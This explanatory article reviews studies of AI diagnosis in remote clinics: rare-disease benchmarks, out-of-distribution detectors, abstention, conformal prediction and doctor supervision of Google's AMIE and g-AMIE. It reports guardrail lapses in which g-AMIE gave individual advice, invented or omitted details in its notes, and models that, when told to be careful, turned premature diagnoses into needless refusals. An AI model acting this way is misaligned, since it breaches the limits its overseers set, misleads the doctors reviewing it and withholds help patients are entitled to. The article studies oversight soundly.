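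Older software can still do better than language models with rare genetic diseases. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models and Exomiser, a program that compares a patient's signs with a catalogue of diseases, on 5,213 published cases. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model. Exomiser also has a fixed list, but it is very long and has separate entries for rare diseases. The language models dated from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones may do better. The cases were also unusually well described, with an average of 16 recorded findings each, which a nurse in a village clinic would rarely have.

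Models' weakness with rare diseases may come from anchoring on common ones, which means settling on a familiar diagnosis and giving too little weight to what doesn't fit. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* gave four models one case in stages, first for a common lung disease and then for a rare disease that affects several organs. The models did well on the common disease and much worse on the rare one. More information helped with the rare disease, but even with all the evidence, the models still had trouble weighing it. *Skin-R1* (2025) reports a cruder failure in which LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that reads images and text, answered "benign", the most common category, in 5,563 of 8,390 cases.

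Favouring common diseases is usually right. If a set of symptoms comes from a common disease in 99 out of 100 patients and from a rare one in the other, a doctor or model that always names the common disease will be correct 99% of the time. Favouring the common disease becomes dangerous when the rare one is serious and the patient has a sign that doesn't fit the common one.

A disease new to medicine poses a different problem because a language model can't have learned its name. A model whose training ended in mid-2019 could not have identified COVID-19, but it might still have flagged the illness as a poor match for any known cause and recommended isolating the patient. These rare-disease studies don't test for that, because they count only whether the model identified the right disease.

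### Why isolation makes this more likely

The clinics that most need remote diagnosis are also more likely to see diseases that a model wasn't trained on. The ISIC training images came from specialist clinics in two European cities and covered eight diagnoses. Cutaneous leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection spread by sandflies, wasn't one of them, but a nurse in an affected part of Africa, Asia or Latin America could see the lasting skin sores it causes every week.

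Patients in remote places also tend to seek care late. By the time a woman has saved enough for the journey, her sore may have crusted over, become infected or been changed by a cream from the market. A model trained on the early form of her disease may then fail to recognize it. Crust alone lowered the share of moles that the ISIC algorithms identified from 82% to 35%, and the share of growths made of blood vessels from 61% to 34%.

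In a city, a patient whose eczema cream fails usually sees another doctor, who may take a skin scraping. In a village, she may return to the same nurse and the same software because the clinic has nobody else to examine her. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists weak performance outside the training data and the lack of a physical examination among the main barriers to replacing doctors, and both apply to the village patient.

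These disadvantages multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of skin patients at a city clinic have an unlisted disease, compared with 5% at a village clinic, and that only the city clinic has a second examiner, who catches half of the resulting errors. Among 1,000 patients, the city clinic leaves five with the wrong diagnosis and the village clinic leaves 50.

A remote doctor can act as the second examiner, though perhaps not fully if she reads the model's answer first. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer from a language model often stuck with their first diagnosis or moved to a worse one. Seeing the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The estimated effect size is extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 6 to more than 5,000.

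### Doctors miss unfamiliar diseases too

Combalia and colleagues also gave ISIC images to 18 dermatologists. On the unlisted conditions, the dermatologists were right only 26% of the time and the algorithms 6%. On most listed conditions, the best algorithms beat the dermatologists. For example, the top three identified 91% of basal cell carcinomas, compared with 70% for the dermatologists.

It also isn't clear that doctors always do better with rare conditions in practice. Pham and colleagues describe a study at eight German university hospitals whose images included rare types of melanoma and unusual parts of the body. The algorithm had higher sensitivity but lower specificity than the dermatologists. However, these were uncommon forms of a disease the algorithm had trained on, so the result doesn't contradict the ISIC findings. For rare diseases in general, Nguyen and colleagues put the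 average delay before a correct diagnosis at four to eight years. Given that delay, a model that ranks the right disease first in even a fifth of very rare cases could be useful, as long as somebody checks its suggestion.

The ISIC comparison was fair in one way, because dermatologists and algorithms had to choose from the same nine categories. But it also kept the dermatologists from doing most of what a doctor does when she doesn't recognise something. In a clinic she can feel the lump, ask where the patient has travelled, send a sample to a laboratory, or tell the patient to come back in a week. She can also ask a colleague whether he has seen anything like it, which is one way doctors discover new diseases.

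The right comparison for the village clinic is what the nurse would do without the software. The model may cover more skin diseases than she knows. But when she doesn't recognise a rash, she may phone a doctor, and a screen showing "eczema, 94%" gives her less reason to call. A fair trial would count the calls she no longer makes as well as the diagnoses she gets right.

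## Can a system recognise an unfamiliar case and hand it over?

A model that can't identify a patient's disease could still protect her by detecting that her case is unlike its training data and handing it to a person. Researchers call the detection step out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives each case a familiarity score and flags the case if the score is too low. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar cases pass, then count how many unfamiliar cases also pass. They also report the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores lower than a randomly chosen familiar one. A detector that guessed at random would have an AUC of 50%.

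### Five ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest score is the highest probability that the model gives to any disease on its list:

$$s(x) = \max_i p_i(x)$$

A cutoff on the model's confidence score flags a rash that the model rates as 40% eczema, 35% psoriasis and 25% ringworm. It misses an infection outside the model's list of diseases that the model labels "eczema, 94%", because the score measures only doubt among the listed diseases. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on medical images and found that some models were more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. One model had learned to recognise the instruments used in gallbladder surgery. Its average probability for the label "grasper" was 79% in familiar footage, but 94% when it gave that label to robotic instruments in footage of kidney operations on pigs.

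The energy score uses the model's raw scores, *z*, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

A higher energy means a less familiar case. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 have an energy of −4.1, while scores of −6, −9 and −10, which give the same probabilities, have an energy of 5.9. This method can therefore flag a rash that matches every known disease poorly, but it still misses an unfamiliar one that matches eczema well. On the four sets of medical images used in *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a detector based on the highest probability missed 82% of unfamiliar images, and one based on energy missed 75%.

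A third method measures distance. Inside the model, each image becomes a list of numbers, *f*(*x*), that describes its features. The detector compares this list with the average for each known disease, *μ*, and takes the shortest distance:

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here Σ records how much the features normally vary, so a small departure counts heavily if familiar images rarely differ in that way. Distance is good at detecting a new camera or an odd colour, but it fails if the model never learned the features that distinguish the new disease. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance score had an AUC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because a model can tell cats from trucks without learning what separates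 a cat from a dog.

Developers can also train several models from different random starting points and flag the cases on which they disagree. If *H* is the entropy of a set of probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, then

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\text{average of the predictions}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

If two models each rate a rash as 50% eczema and 50% psoriasis, both predictions are uncertain, but the disagreement between them is zero. If one model gives 90% to eczema and the other gives 90% to psoriasis, the disagreement is about half a bit. But models trained on the same photographs often make the same mistake with the same confidence. Li and colleagues point out that the models also agree more closely as the training set grows, which makes disagreement less useful as a warning.

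The last option is to train an "other" category, which works if the new cases resemble the examples developers chose for it. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". The model correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. A related method trains the model to give every known category equal probability when an image belongs to none of them. In their tests, this improved the detection of most new categories but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects. Accuracy could fall in the same way at a clinic with an unusual camera.

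Li and colleagues conclude that methods that look for uncertain predictions or unusual features are "fundamentally" misdirected, since neither is the same as a case from outside the training data. This is right in theory but perhaps too harsh in practice. A detector can be useful if someone has measured how often it catches the cases that matter, but few published tests measure this.

### Easy tests and hard tests

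A chest X-ray model trained on adults may be given a holiday photograph, a child's X-ray, or an adult X-ray showing a disease it wasn't trained to recognise. *CLASP* (2026) tests detectors on all three kinds of image, using a model trained to recognise only normal lungs and pneumonia. *MARVEL* (2026) places unseen categories from the same data source at the hardest end of its range of tests, because only the condition shown in those images is unfamiliar.

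Detectors can be almost perfect when unfamiliar images look very different from the expected ones. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical software company VUNO, used 61,143 images to test whether software could tell a standard colour photograph of the retina from anything else, such as a brain scan or a picture of a mouth. A deep neural network and a much simpler program both had an AUC of 100%. The simple program used 39 hand-designed measurements, and the most useful ones included whether the picture was round and had dark corners. It took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and the network took 183, but the network was slightly faster when loading time was excluded.

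A check like this is easy to install and worth having, since a nurse in a hurry will sometimes upload the wrong file. But a photograph of a retina with an unlisted disease is also round with dark corners, so it will pass the check.

In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) report that their detector distinguished side-view chest X-rays from frontal ones with 97.5% accuracy in the best of five settings and 82.5% in the worst. They also cite earlier research in which the highest-probability score had an AUC of only 52.85% on COVID-19 data.

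The gap also appears when the same detector is tested in both ways. In the table below, the familiar images are microscope images of cells from one type of tumour. The easy tests use cells from other medical procedures with different stains, and the hard tests use cells from other types of tumour. The first four results come from Gutbrod and colleagues, and the last two come from *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same collection of images.

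| Detector | AUC, easy tests | AUC, hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 80.9% | 55.9% |
| Energy | 84.5% | 56.9% |
| Disagreement (between runs with parts of the model switched off) | 80.9% | 55.8% |
| Distance | 90.9% | 63.2% |
| PALM (distance, with specially trained features) | 99.4% | 64.5% |
| DIsoN | 98.3% | 69.0% |

PALM is the best of the six on the easy tests, but DIsoN beats it on the hard ones, so a buyer who chose by the easy tests would pick the wrong product. DIsoN trains a network to separate each new image from the training images, and treats the image as unfamiliar if the network succeeds quickly. This takes 40 seconds to four minutes per image and needs a connection to the developer's computers throughout, which a remote clinic may not have.

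Even the hard tests are often easier than they look. The best detector in Gutbrod and colleagues' comparison, which combined distances from several layers of the model, had an average AUC of 96% on hard tests. But its developers had tuned it on examples of unfamiliar images, and it relied heavily on differences between scanners and stains. It almost perfectly distinguished another species' tumour type from the training images when the scanner and hospital had also changed, but did much worse on a human tumour type from the same scanner and hospital. This last test is closest to the village clinic's problem, where the nurse uses the usual camera and only the disease is new.

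Images that look obviously different to people can also be hard for a detector to recognise as unfamiliar. In the surgical tests, pictures of bowel polyps and eye operations counted as easy, yet the highest-probability score had an AUC of 33% on them, compared with 50% on the hard ones. An AUC below 50% means the detector tended to rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones.

Newer detectors are improving. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares each slide with a text description and a single example of each known disease. With the two most common kinds of lung cancer as the known diseases, it had an AUC of 99.96% on slides with a different stain, about 97% on lung tissue without cancer, and 87% on rare lung cancers, where the five best rival methods scored between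 69% and 80%. The 87% is progress, but it comes from 115 slides, and hospital laboratories prepare slides far more uniformly than nurses take photographs.

### Unfamiliar doesn't always mean wrong

Abstention means that the system declines to answer and passes the case to a person. A fetal-ultrasound study suggests that a system that abstains on whatever looks unfamiliar can pass on the wrong cases.

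Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, trained a model to recognise whether an ultrasound image showed a fetus's abdomen, brain, thighbone or chest. They trained it on about four fifths of a set of 8,963 images from advanced scanners. It was less accurate on images from a second site, and less accurate still on African images from older scanners, so a way to detect risky images would have been useful. The researchers tried eight methods of measuring uncertainty on this task and on three others, which were identifying the scanner, the type of image and the mother's weight group. They trained five models for each combination of method and task, or 160 in total.

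The models that had learned to identify scanners were best at detecting images from the other sites. The researchers then let the body-part model skip the most uncertain images and measured its accuracy on the rest. The scanner models' uncertainty was generally less useful for choosing which images to skip than the body-part model's own.

A detector that flags images from unfamiliar scanners can send the wrong cases to a doctor. It may flag a grainy image from an old scanner that obviously shows a brain, but miss an image from the usual scanner that falls halfway between the abdomen and the chest, which the doctor needs to see. In a clinic that owns only an old scanner, it might flag nearly everyone. Wong and colleagues recommend judging a detector by how well it finds changed data if the aim is to monitor a service, and by the accuracy of the system's answers on the cases it doesn't refer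 if the aim is to refer difficult cases.

### When to abstain, and to whom

A simple rule for abstaining compares costs. The system should hand over a case if

$$(1 - p_{\max}) \times \text{cost of a wrong answer} > \text{cost of a hand-over}$$

If a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as 20 hand-overs, the system should hand the case over whenever its chance of error is above 5%. This rule needs calibrated probabilities, so it protects patients with ambiguous cases of familiar diseases better than patients with unfamiliar diseases.

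Learning to defer also accounts for the doctor's accuracy. Developers train the system on past decisions by both the model and the doctor, and it hands over a case when the doctor is more likely to be right. If a photograph is too dark for either of them to read, handing it over wastes the doctor's time, and the nurse should take another picture. But the training data contain no decisions about a disease that nobody has seen, so the system's estimate of who would do better with it is a guess.

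A system that defers the right cases in a study also needs more work before a clinic can use it. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a language-model system that recommends epilepsy drugs in a low-resource setting and gives each recommendation a confidence score. The researchers chose the confidence thresholds afterwards, to show how accuracy rose as the system answered fewer cases. They caution that a clinic would have to set the threshold before use, check it as the mix of patients changed, and arrange for someone to review the deferred cases. They also counted a recommendation as correct if it matched the treating doctor's prescription, but those prescriptions may partly reflect which drugs the clinic could get.

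Language models can abstain by asking a question or declining to diagnose, but they don't do it reliably. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested them on psychiatric cases that revealed information in stages. The most accurate models still diagnosed too early and asked too few questions. Two models with medical training, Med42-8B and MedGemma-27B, were among the least accurate and abstained too little. Telling models to be careful mostly replaced premature diagnoses with needless refusals, and giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more time to reason didn't solve the problem. Newer models may do better, but a clinic shouldn't assume so without testing them.

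Withholding a prediction also affects the person using the software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) used 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. When the software withheld some of its predictions, clinicians were less affected overall by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, but they missed more disease. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

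### Lists with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives the nurse a list of possible diseases instead of a single answer, with a guarantee about how often the list includes the right one. Suppose a service has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses and wants its lists to be right 90% of the time. For each patient, it looks up the probability that the model gave to the correct disease, and it ranks these figures from highest to lowest. If the 90th figure is 15%, the service lists every disease to which the model gives a new patient at least a 15% probability:

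$$C(x) = \{\,i : p_i(x) \ge 0.15\,\}, \qquad P(\text{true disease} \in C(x)) \ge 0.90$$

If a system gives a rash probabilities of 60% for eczema, 30% for ringworm and 10% for psoriasis, its list contains eczema and ringworm. A clinic could hand over every patient whose list has more than one entry.

The guarantee needs no assumptions about how the model works, and it holds even for a poor model, though the lists will be long. But it requires the new patients and the 99 earlier ones to be exchangeable, meaning they come from the same mix and could have arrived in any order. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) note in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that coverage, the share of lists that include the right answer, can fail once the data change. Coverage is zero for a disease that isn't among the model's options, because the right answer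 can't appear on any list. The infection that the model labels "eczema, 94%" gets a list containing only eczema, which looks like certainty. An empty list would be a useful warning, but a three-disease model can't produce one at this threshold, since its highest probability is always at least 33%.

Failures can be large even with familiar diseases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease whose lists of possible answers were meant to include the correct one for 90% of patients. The lists did so for up to 97% of patients in data like those used for calibration, but for only 22% to 25% of patients from a different database. Two of the models gave almost all of the new patients a list with one answer, which was wrong for about three quarters of them. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under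 Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, found that lists with the same 90% target included the correct answer in anywhere from 12% to 100% of cases after the data changed. Two standard tests detected a change in every task, so they couldn't identify the tasks in which the lists had fallen far below the target.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resampled images it had already used and found that a change in how common each disease is can by itself break the guarantee. The remedy, as with the other kinds of calibration, is to recalibrate on a new set of local patients with known diagnoses.

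The guarantee also holds only on average. If nine tenths of patients get lists that are right 95% of the time and the rest get lists that are right 45% of the time, overall coverage is still 90%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports this pattern in a test on everyday photographs, a tenth of them from an altered set. Standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but fell short on the images for which the model was least reliable, which are comparable to the patients a hand-over is supposed to help.

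### A doctor in the loop

Ye and colleagues designed CHILD to improve a detector after installation by using a small number of doctors' reviews. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary detector scores each new case for familiarity.
2. CHILD looks at all the scores so far and finds the boundary that best divides them into a low group and a high group.
3. It asks a doctor to review cases just on the familiar-looking side of that boundary, where a mistake would let an unknown disease through. The doctor reviews at most 5% of cases.
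4. It stores the features of each reviewed case, marked as known or unknown.
5. It lowers the familiarity score of later cases that resemble a confirmed unknown and raises the score of those that resemble a confirmed known one.

The model doesn't change, so the adjustments are easier to inspect than retraining would be. Ye and colleagues added CHILD to the strongest existing detector they tested and measured the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly passed.

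| Images | Detector alone | With CHILD |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 4 known diagnoses | 85.4% | 67.7% |
| Skin diseases, 40 known diagnoses | 75.7% | 73.7% |
| Bowel tissue | 51.3% | 22.4% |
| Breast tissue | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| **Average** | **72.6%** | **60.3%** |

Nearly all the improvement came from two of the four sets, and on average six in ten unfamiliar images still pass. Choosing the cases for review carefully also helped less than one would expect from the design. When the researchers chose them at random and kept the rest of the method, an average of 62.5% passed.

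Ye and colleagues used the images' existing labels in place of a doctor's answers, so every review was correct and arrived before the next case. Real reviews take time, and the reviewer may not recognise the disease either. The tests also included many unfamiliar diseases. In one set, 158 of the 198 skin conditions were unknown to the model. If only 5 patients in 1,000 have an unknown disease, the scores may not form two groups, and CHILD would have very few confirmed unknowns to learn from. Later adjustments do not help the first patient with a new disease unless CHILD picks her case for review.

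### What a hand-over costs

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 5 of whom have a disease absent from the model's training data. Suppose also that a detector catches 80% of such cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It refers 4 of the 5 and about 100 of the other 995, so a doctor must review about 104 people, or 26 for each case found. At five minutes each, that takes nearly nine hours. If they have to travel to a hospital, the roughly 100 people flagged wrongly may each lose a day's wages.

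Published detectors would do worse than this invented one. With CHILD's average result and a threshold that passes 95% of familiar cases, the clinic would hand over about 52 people to find 2 unfamiliar cases. With the highest-probability score, it would hand over about 51 to find 1.

Some of the people referred without the new disease will have a familiar one that is hard to diagnose, so a doctor's time with them isn't all wasted. If the new disease spreads, a larger share of referrals will be people who have it. With 50 cases among the 1,000 patients, the hypothetical detector refers 135 people and finds 40 of the cases. A sudden rise in abstentions may also be a sign of an outbreak.

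### When nobody is there to receive the case

A hand-over helps only if someone receives it and can do something useful. If the remote doctor has three hours for those 104 cases, she can read 36. If she reads them in random order, those 36 will include one or two of the four people with the new disease. She may not recognise the disease, but she can still order a test or arrange a visit.

When no doctor is available, withholding the model's answer can do harm. Suppose the model would have been right about 85 of the 100 familiar patients whom the detector flagged. Abstaining leaves all 100 with only the nurse's judgement, to spare four people a confident mistake. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on what the nurse would do with the answer. A soothing cream does little damage if the rash turns out to be something else, but putting a steroid cream on an infection, or sending home someone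 with a collapsed lung, can do a great deal.

A clinic should therefore decide in advance what happens to a patient when the system abstains and nobody answers. Some sensible defaults are:

- **Never show an abstention as a negative result.** The screen should read "not assessed", and the patient's record should too.
- **Give the reason.** A blurred picture calls for another picture. Doubt between two known diseases may call for a laboratory test, and an unfamiliar case needs a person.
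- **Put danger signs first.** A patient who is struggling to breathe, confused or getting worse quickly goes to hospital, whatever the software's score. The remote doctor should read urgent cases first, not the ones with the strangest images.
- **Set a deadline.** If no doctor replies within an agreed time, the nurse phones a named backup or arranges transport. The software must not quietly release its original answer when the time runs out.
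- **Hold back treatments that are dangerous if the diagnosis is wrong.** The nurse can still treat pain, keep a wound clean and isolate someone who may be infectious.
- **Book the patient's return before she leaves.** If nobody can examine her today, she needs a date to come back and a list of changes that should bring her back sooner.

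## How can a distant doctor supervise AI consultations?

A doctor who sees only the cases that software refers to her knows nothing about the rest. A stricter service has her supervise every AI consultation. In asynchronous oversight, she reviews the AI's work after the conversation and authorises any advice before the patient gets it. In live supervision, she watches the conversation and can interrupt. In staged release, she checks every case at first and fewer later, as the system builds a track record.

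| | Asynchronous oversight | Live supervision | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What she sees** | Transcript, medical note and draft message | Every message as it appears | The AI's file and recommendation, later only for a sample |
| **When** | After the conversation, before any advice | During the conversation | Before the decision takes effect, later only afterwards |
| **What she can do** | Edit, approve or ask for another consultation | Interrupt, correct or stop | Approve or refuse, later only put mistakes right |

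### The AI asks, the doctor decides

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted Google's AMIE for asynchronous oversight. They call the new version guardrailed-AMIE, or g-AMIE. Its guardrail is a ban on individual medical advice, which covers any diagnosis, treatment, test or referral tailored to the patient. A consultation by text chat runs as follows:

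1. g-AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family until it can draw up a list of possible diagnoses.
2. It asks narrower questions to tell those diagnoses apart.
3. It summarises what it has heard, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a doctor will review the conversation.
4. It writes a note in four parts: what the patient reported, what anyone measured, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
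5. The doctor reads the note on a screen that shows the full transcript beside it. She can edit almost everything, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

A second program checks each of g-AMIE's replies before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual advice, the program tries up to three times to rewrite it.

In one test, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with a stomach ulcer. g-AMIE asked about her burning pain, her meals and her medicine, then read back a summary and asked whether it had missed anything. The woman said that her vomit had twice looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach, and that g-AMIE hadn't asked about this. Without that final question, the doctor might never have learned the most urgent fact in the case, because she works from the transcript and can't see the patient.

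The doctor added safety advice to the message, but her final plan didn't name a dose of acid-lowering medicine or specify a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes many ulcers. When human clinicians took the same patient's history, the reviewed plans included both.

### Sixty cases with actors

Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians who were also barred from giving advice. One group had 20 primary care doctors, most with less than five years of independent practice. The other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who had more experience on average. Actors played each of 60 invented patients three times, once for g-AMIE and once for each group. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had taken the history, and 19 others rated the results.

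| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervising doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters favourable about the overall result | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, 64% compared with 40% to 52% for the clinicians. Nobody needs to ask about every sign on such a list, so a score below 100% isn't a failure in itself.

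These results come from a comparison that favored the AI. Doctors learn to form a diagnosis while talking to a patient and to discuss it with them, but in this study they had to keep it to themselves. They also had to type, and nobody trained them for the task. Stutz and Harris (2025) write in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the workflow suited the AI and probably made the clinicians look much worse than they are. They warn against reading the results as proof that g-AMIE is better than clinicians. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Google's parent company, which also funded it.

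The study also had no comparison group in which doctors saw patients in their usual way. It therefore can't show whether patients do better with a supervised AI than with a doctor or, more relevant to a village clinic, with a nurse who phones a doctor. It can still support the claim that an AI can take a history and prepare a file that a doctor can use.

### When the guardrail fails

g-AMIE may have given individual advice in 6 of its 60 conversations. Raters didn't consider any of these a definite breach, whereas they found definite breaches in 15% of the doctors' conversations and 5% of the other clinicians'. The g-AMIE lapses seem mild. In one, it told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. When another patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, it declined to discuss specific possibilities.

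However, only one person rated each conversation, and people disagree about what counts as advice. When three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations, their agreement was 80%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model behind the checking program, matched the final labels about 96% of the time. Those conversations averaged 13 turns, so if the errors were independent, about 41% of conversations would contain at least one. Many would be harmless, such as a needless rewrite of a polite question, and g-AMIE has its own instructions to avoid advice. Still, a service should count failures per patient as well as per reply.

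The guardrail can also do harm when it works perfectly. On a strict reading, it stops g-AMIE from telling a patient to go to hospital now, because that is a recommendation tailored to the patient. The woman with signs of a bleeding stomach shouldn't have to wait for a doctor to reach her file. The guardrail needs a written exception for danger signs, which should trigger an immediate instruction to the patient and a call to someone on duty. The supervising doctors can't be the only safeguard, since plans in all three groups sometimes left out an urgent referral that the patient needed.

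### What the doctor's review adds

In the g-AMIE study, independent raters judged that the doctors' edits improved diagnostic quality in about 4 of 60 cases, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in the rest. They thought the doctor made the right decision about the message in half of the cases and didn't edit it appropriately in another 43%.

The doctors' review improved g-AMIE's follow-up plans and corrected details that it had invented or left out. Its diagnoses were already good, so the review had more room to worsen them than to improve them. In one case, g-AMIE omitted the patient's pain in the upper right of the belly and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, partly because that pain was missing. A doctor can catch such a mistake by comparing the note with the transcript, but not by reading the note alone. The human clinicians misremembered details at least as often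 as g-AMIE did.

The supervising doctors and the raters may also have applied different standards. Some doctors edited for the patient, some for the next clinician and some for billing. A service could reduce these differences by telling its reviewers what to check for, and by training them, which the study didn't do.

The reviewers could only send the message or request another consultation. In interviews, they also asked to be able to phone the patient, order tests and call an ambulance. For a remote clinic, the most useful addition might be a direct line to the nurse. g-AMIE often left the measurements section of the note empty, even when the patient could have reported a temperature or pulse. A nurse could take those measurements in a few minutes, and could press on the woman's belly while the doctor waits.

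### How many cases one doctor can check

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken doctors in an earlier AMIE study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*. If a text consultation took 20 minutes, a review would take about 12, and a doctor could review about 40 cases in eight hours instead of seeing 24 patients.

Some reviews lead to more work. The doctors didn't accept g-AMIE's message in 6.7% of cases and asked for a follow-up instead. If the same doctor provides those consultations, then with *H* as her working time and *T* as the length of a consultation,

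$$\text{cases per day} = \frac{H}{0.6\,T + 0.067\,T} \approx 1.5 \times \frac{H}{T}$$

The doctor can handle about 36 cases by supervising the AI, compared with 24 by text chat. The increase is about 50% however long each consultation lasts.

That is a useful gain, but it wouldn't transform a region with one doctor for tens of thousands of people. The estimate may also be too high, because the two times come from different studies with different doctors, and typing is a slow way to hold a consultation. Brodeur and colleagues, who tested AMIE in the Boston clinic, note that restricting doctors to text doesn't reflect real practice. If the same doctor could complete the consultation in 12 minutes by talking to the patient, reviewing the AI's file would save her no time.

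Few doctors could do this for eight hours a day. The doctors Vedadi and colleagues interviewed found editing mentally demanding. In five hours, a doctor would get through about 22 cases instead of 36. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians', so they took longer to check, and doctors often cut its explanation of why it ranked the diagnoses as it did. Shorter notes would speed up the work, but a doctor who wants to test the AI's reasoning needs that explanation, so it might be better to collapse it than to delete it.

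With asynchronous oversight, the doctor doesn't have to be free when the patient is, which matters a great deal across time zones and bad connections. Vedadi and colleagues argue that this removes the bottleneck of clinician availability in live review, but it removes only part of it, because a doctor still has to spend time on every case. The AI can talk to any number of patients at once, so the queue can grow quickly. If 45 people a day use the service and the doctor clears 36 files, the backlog grows by nine a day. After four days, a new patient waits an extra day for an answer. A service has to limit consultations to the number its reviewers can handle, or it will pressure them to approve files they haven't read properly.

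### Watching as it happens

In the Boston study of 100 patients, a doctor watched every chat with AMIE on a shared screen and could stop the chat. Google Research compares this to how senior doctors supervise trainees. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses. It presented them as topics to raise with their own doctor, whom they saw within five days. Live supervision was more important here because a mistake would reach the patient at once.

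Seven doctors shared the supervision. After each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient on the same video call, answered questions and corrected any errors. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment to read all the transcripts.

The supervisors never had to stop a chat, which still leaves room for a true rate of about 3 in 100. To see where that limit comes from, suppose that each chat has the same chance *p* of needing a stop. The chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The largest *p* that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

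$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3\%$$

A quick version of the rule divides 3 by the number of cases. For g-AMIE's 60 conversations without a definite breach, this gives a limit of 5%. A service would need about 3,000 consecutive conversations without a stop to lower the limit to 1 in 1,000.

The limit also applies only to similar patients. The clinic had ruled out emergencies beforehand, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would safely send patients to emergency care. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer, which would exclude most people in a village. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge the AI or test its limits.

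Careful screening still missed two of the 114 patients who began the process. During the chat, one turned out to have a concern about pregnancy and the other about mental health, both of which the study excluded. The reasons recorded for their appointments differed from what they wanted to discuss. A service that plans to keep such patients away from its AI should expect some to get through screening.

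The supervisors' three smaller interventions may be more informative than the absence of larger ones. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE after it placed a past operation in the future. Three in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Two of the three concerned emergencies, for which the timing of advice matters most, and a doctor who reviewed the transcript that evening might have asked the same questions too late.

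AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, and its first choice matched that diagnosis in 55. Raters who didn't know the source found no significant difference in overall quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors', though they considered the doctors' plans more practical and better value. But the doctors had access to AMIE's list before they saw the patient, and in 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so some of the agreement may come from doctors adopting AMIE's suggestions.

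Each patient took up the time of two doctors, first the supervisor and then the doctor they had come to see. That makes sense for a first trial with real patients or whenever a clinic introduces a new system, but not as a permanent arrangement.

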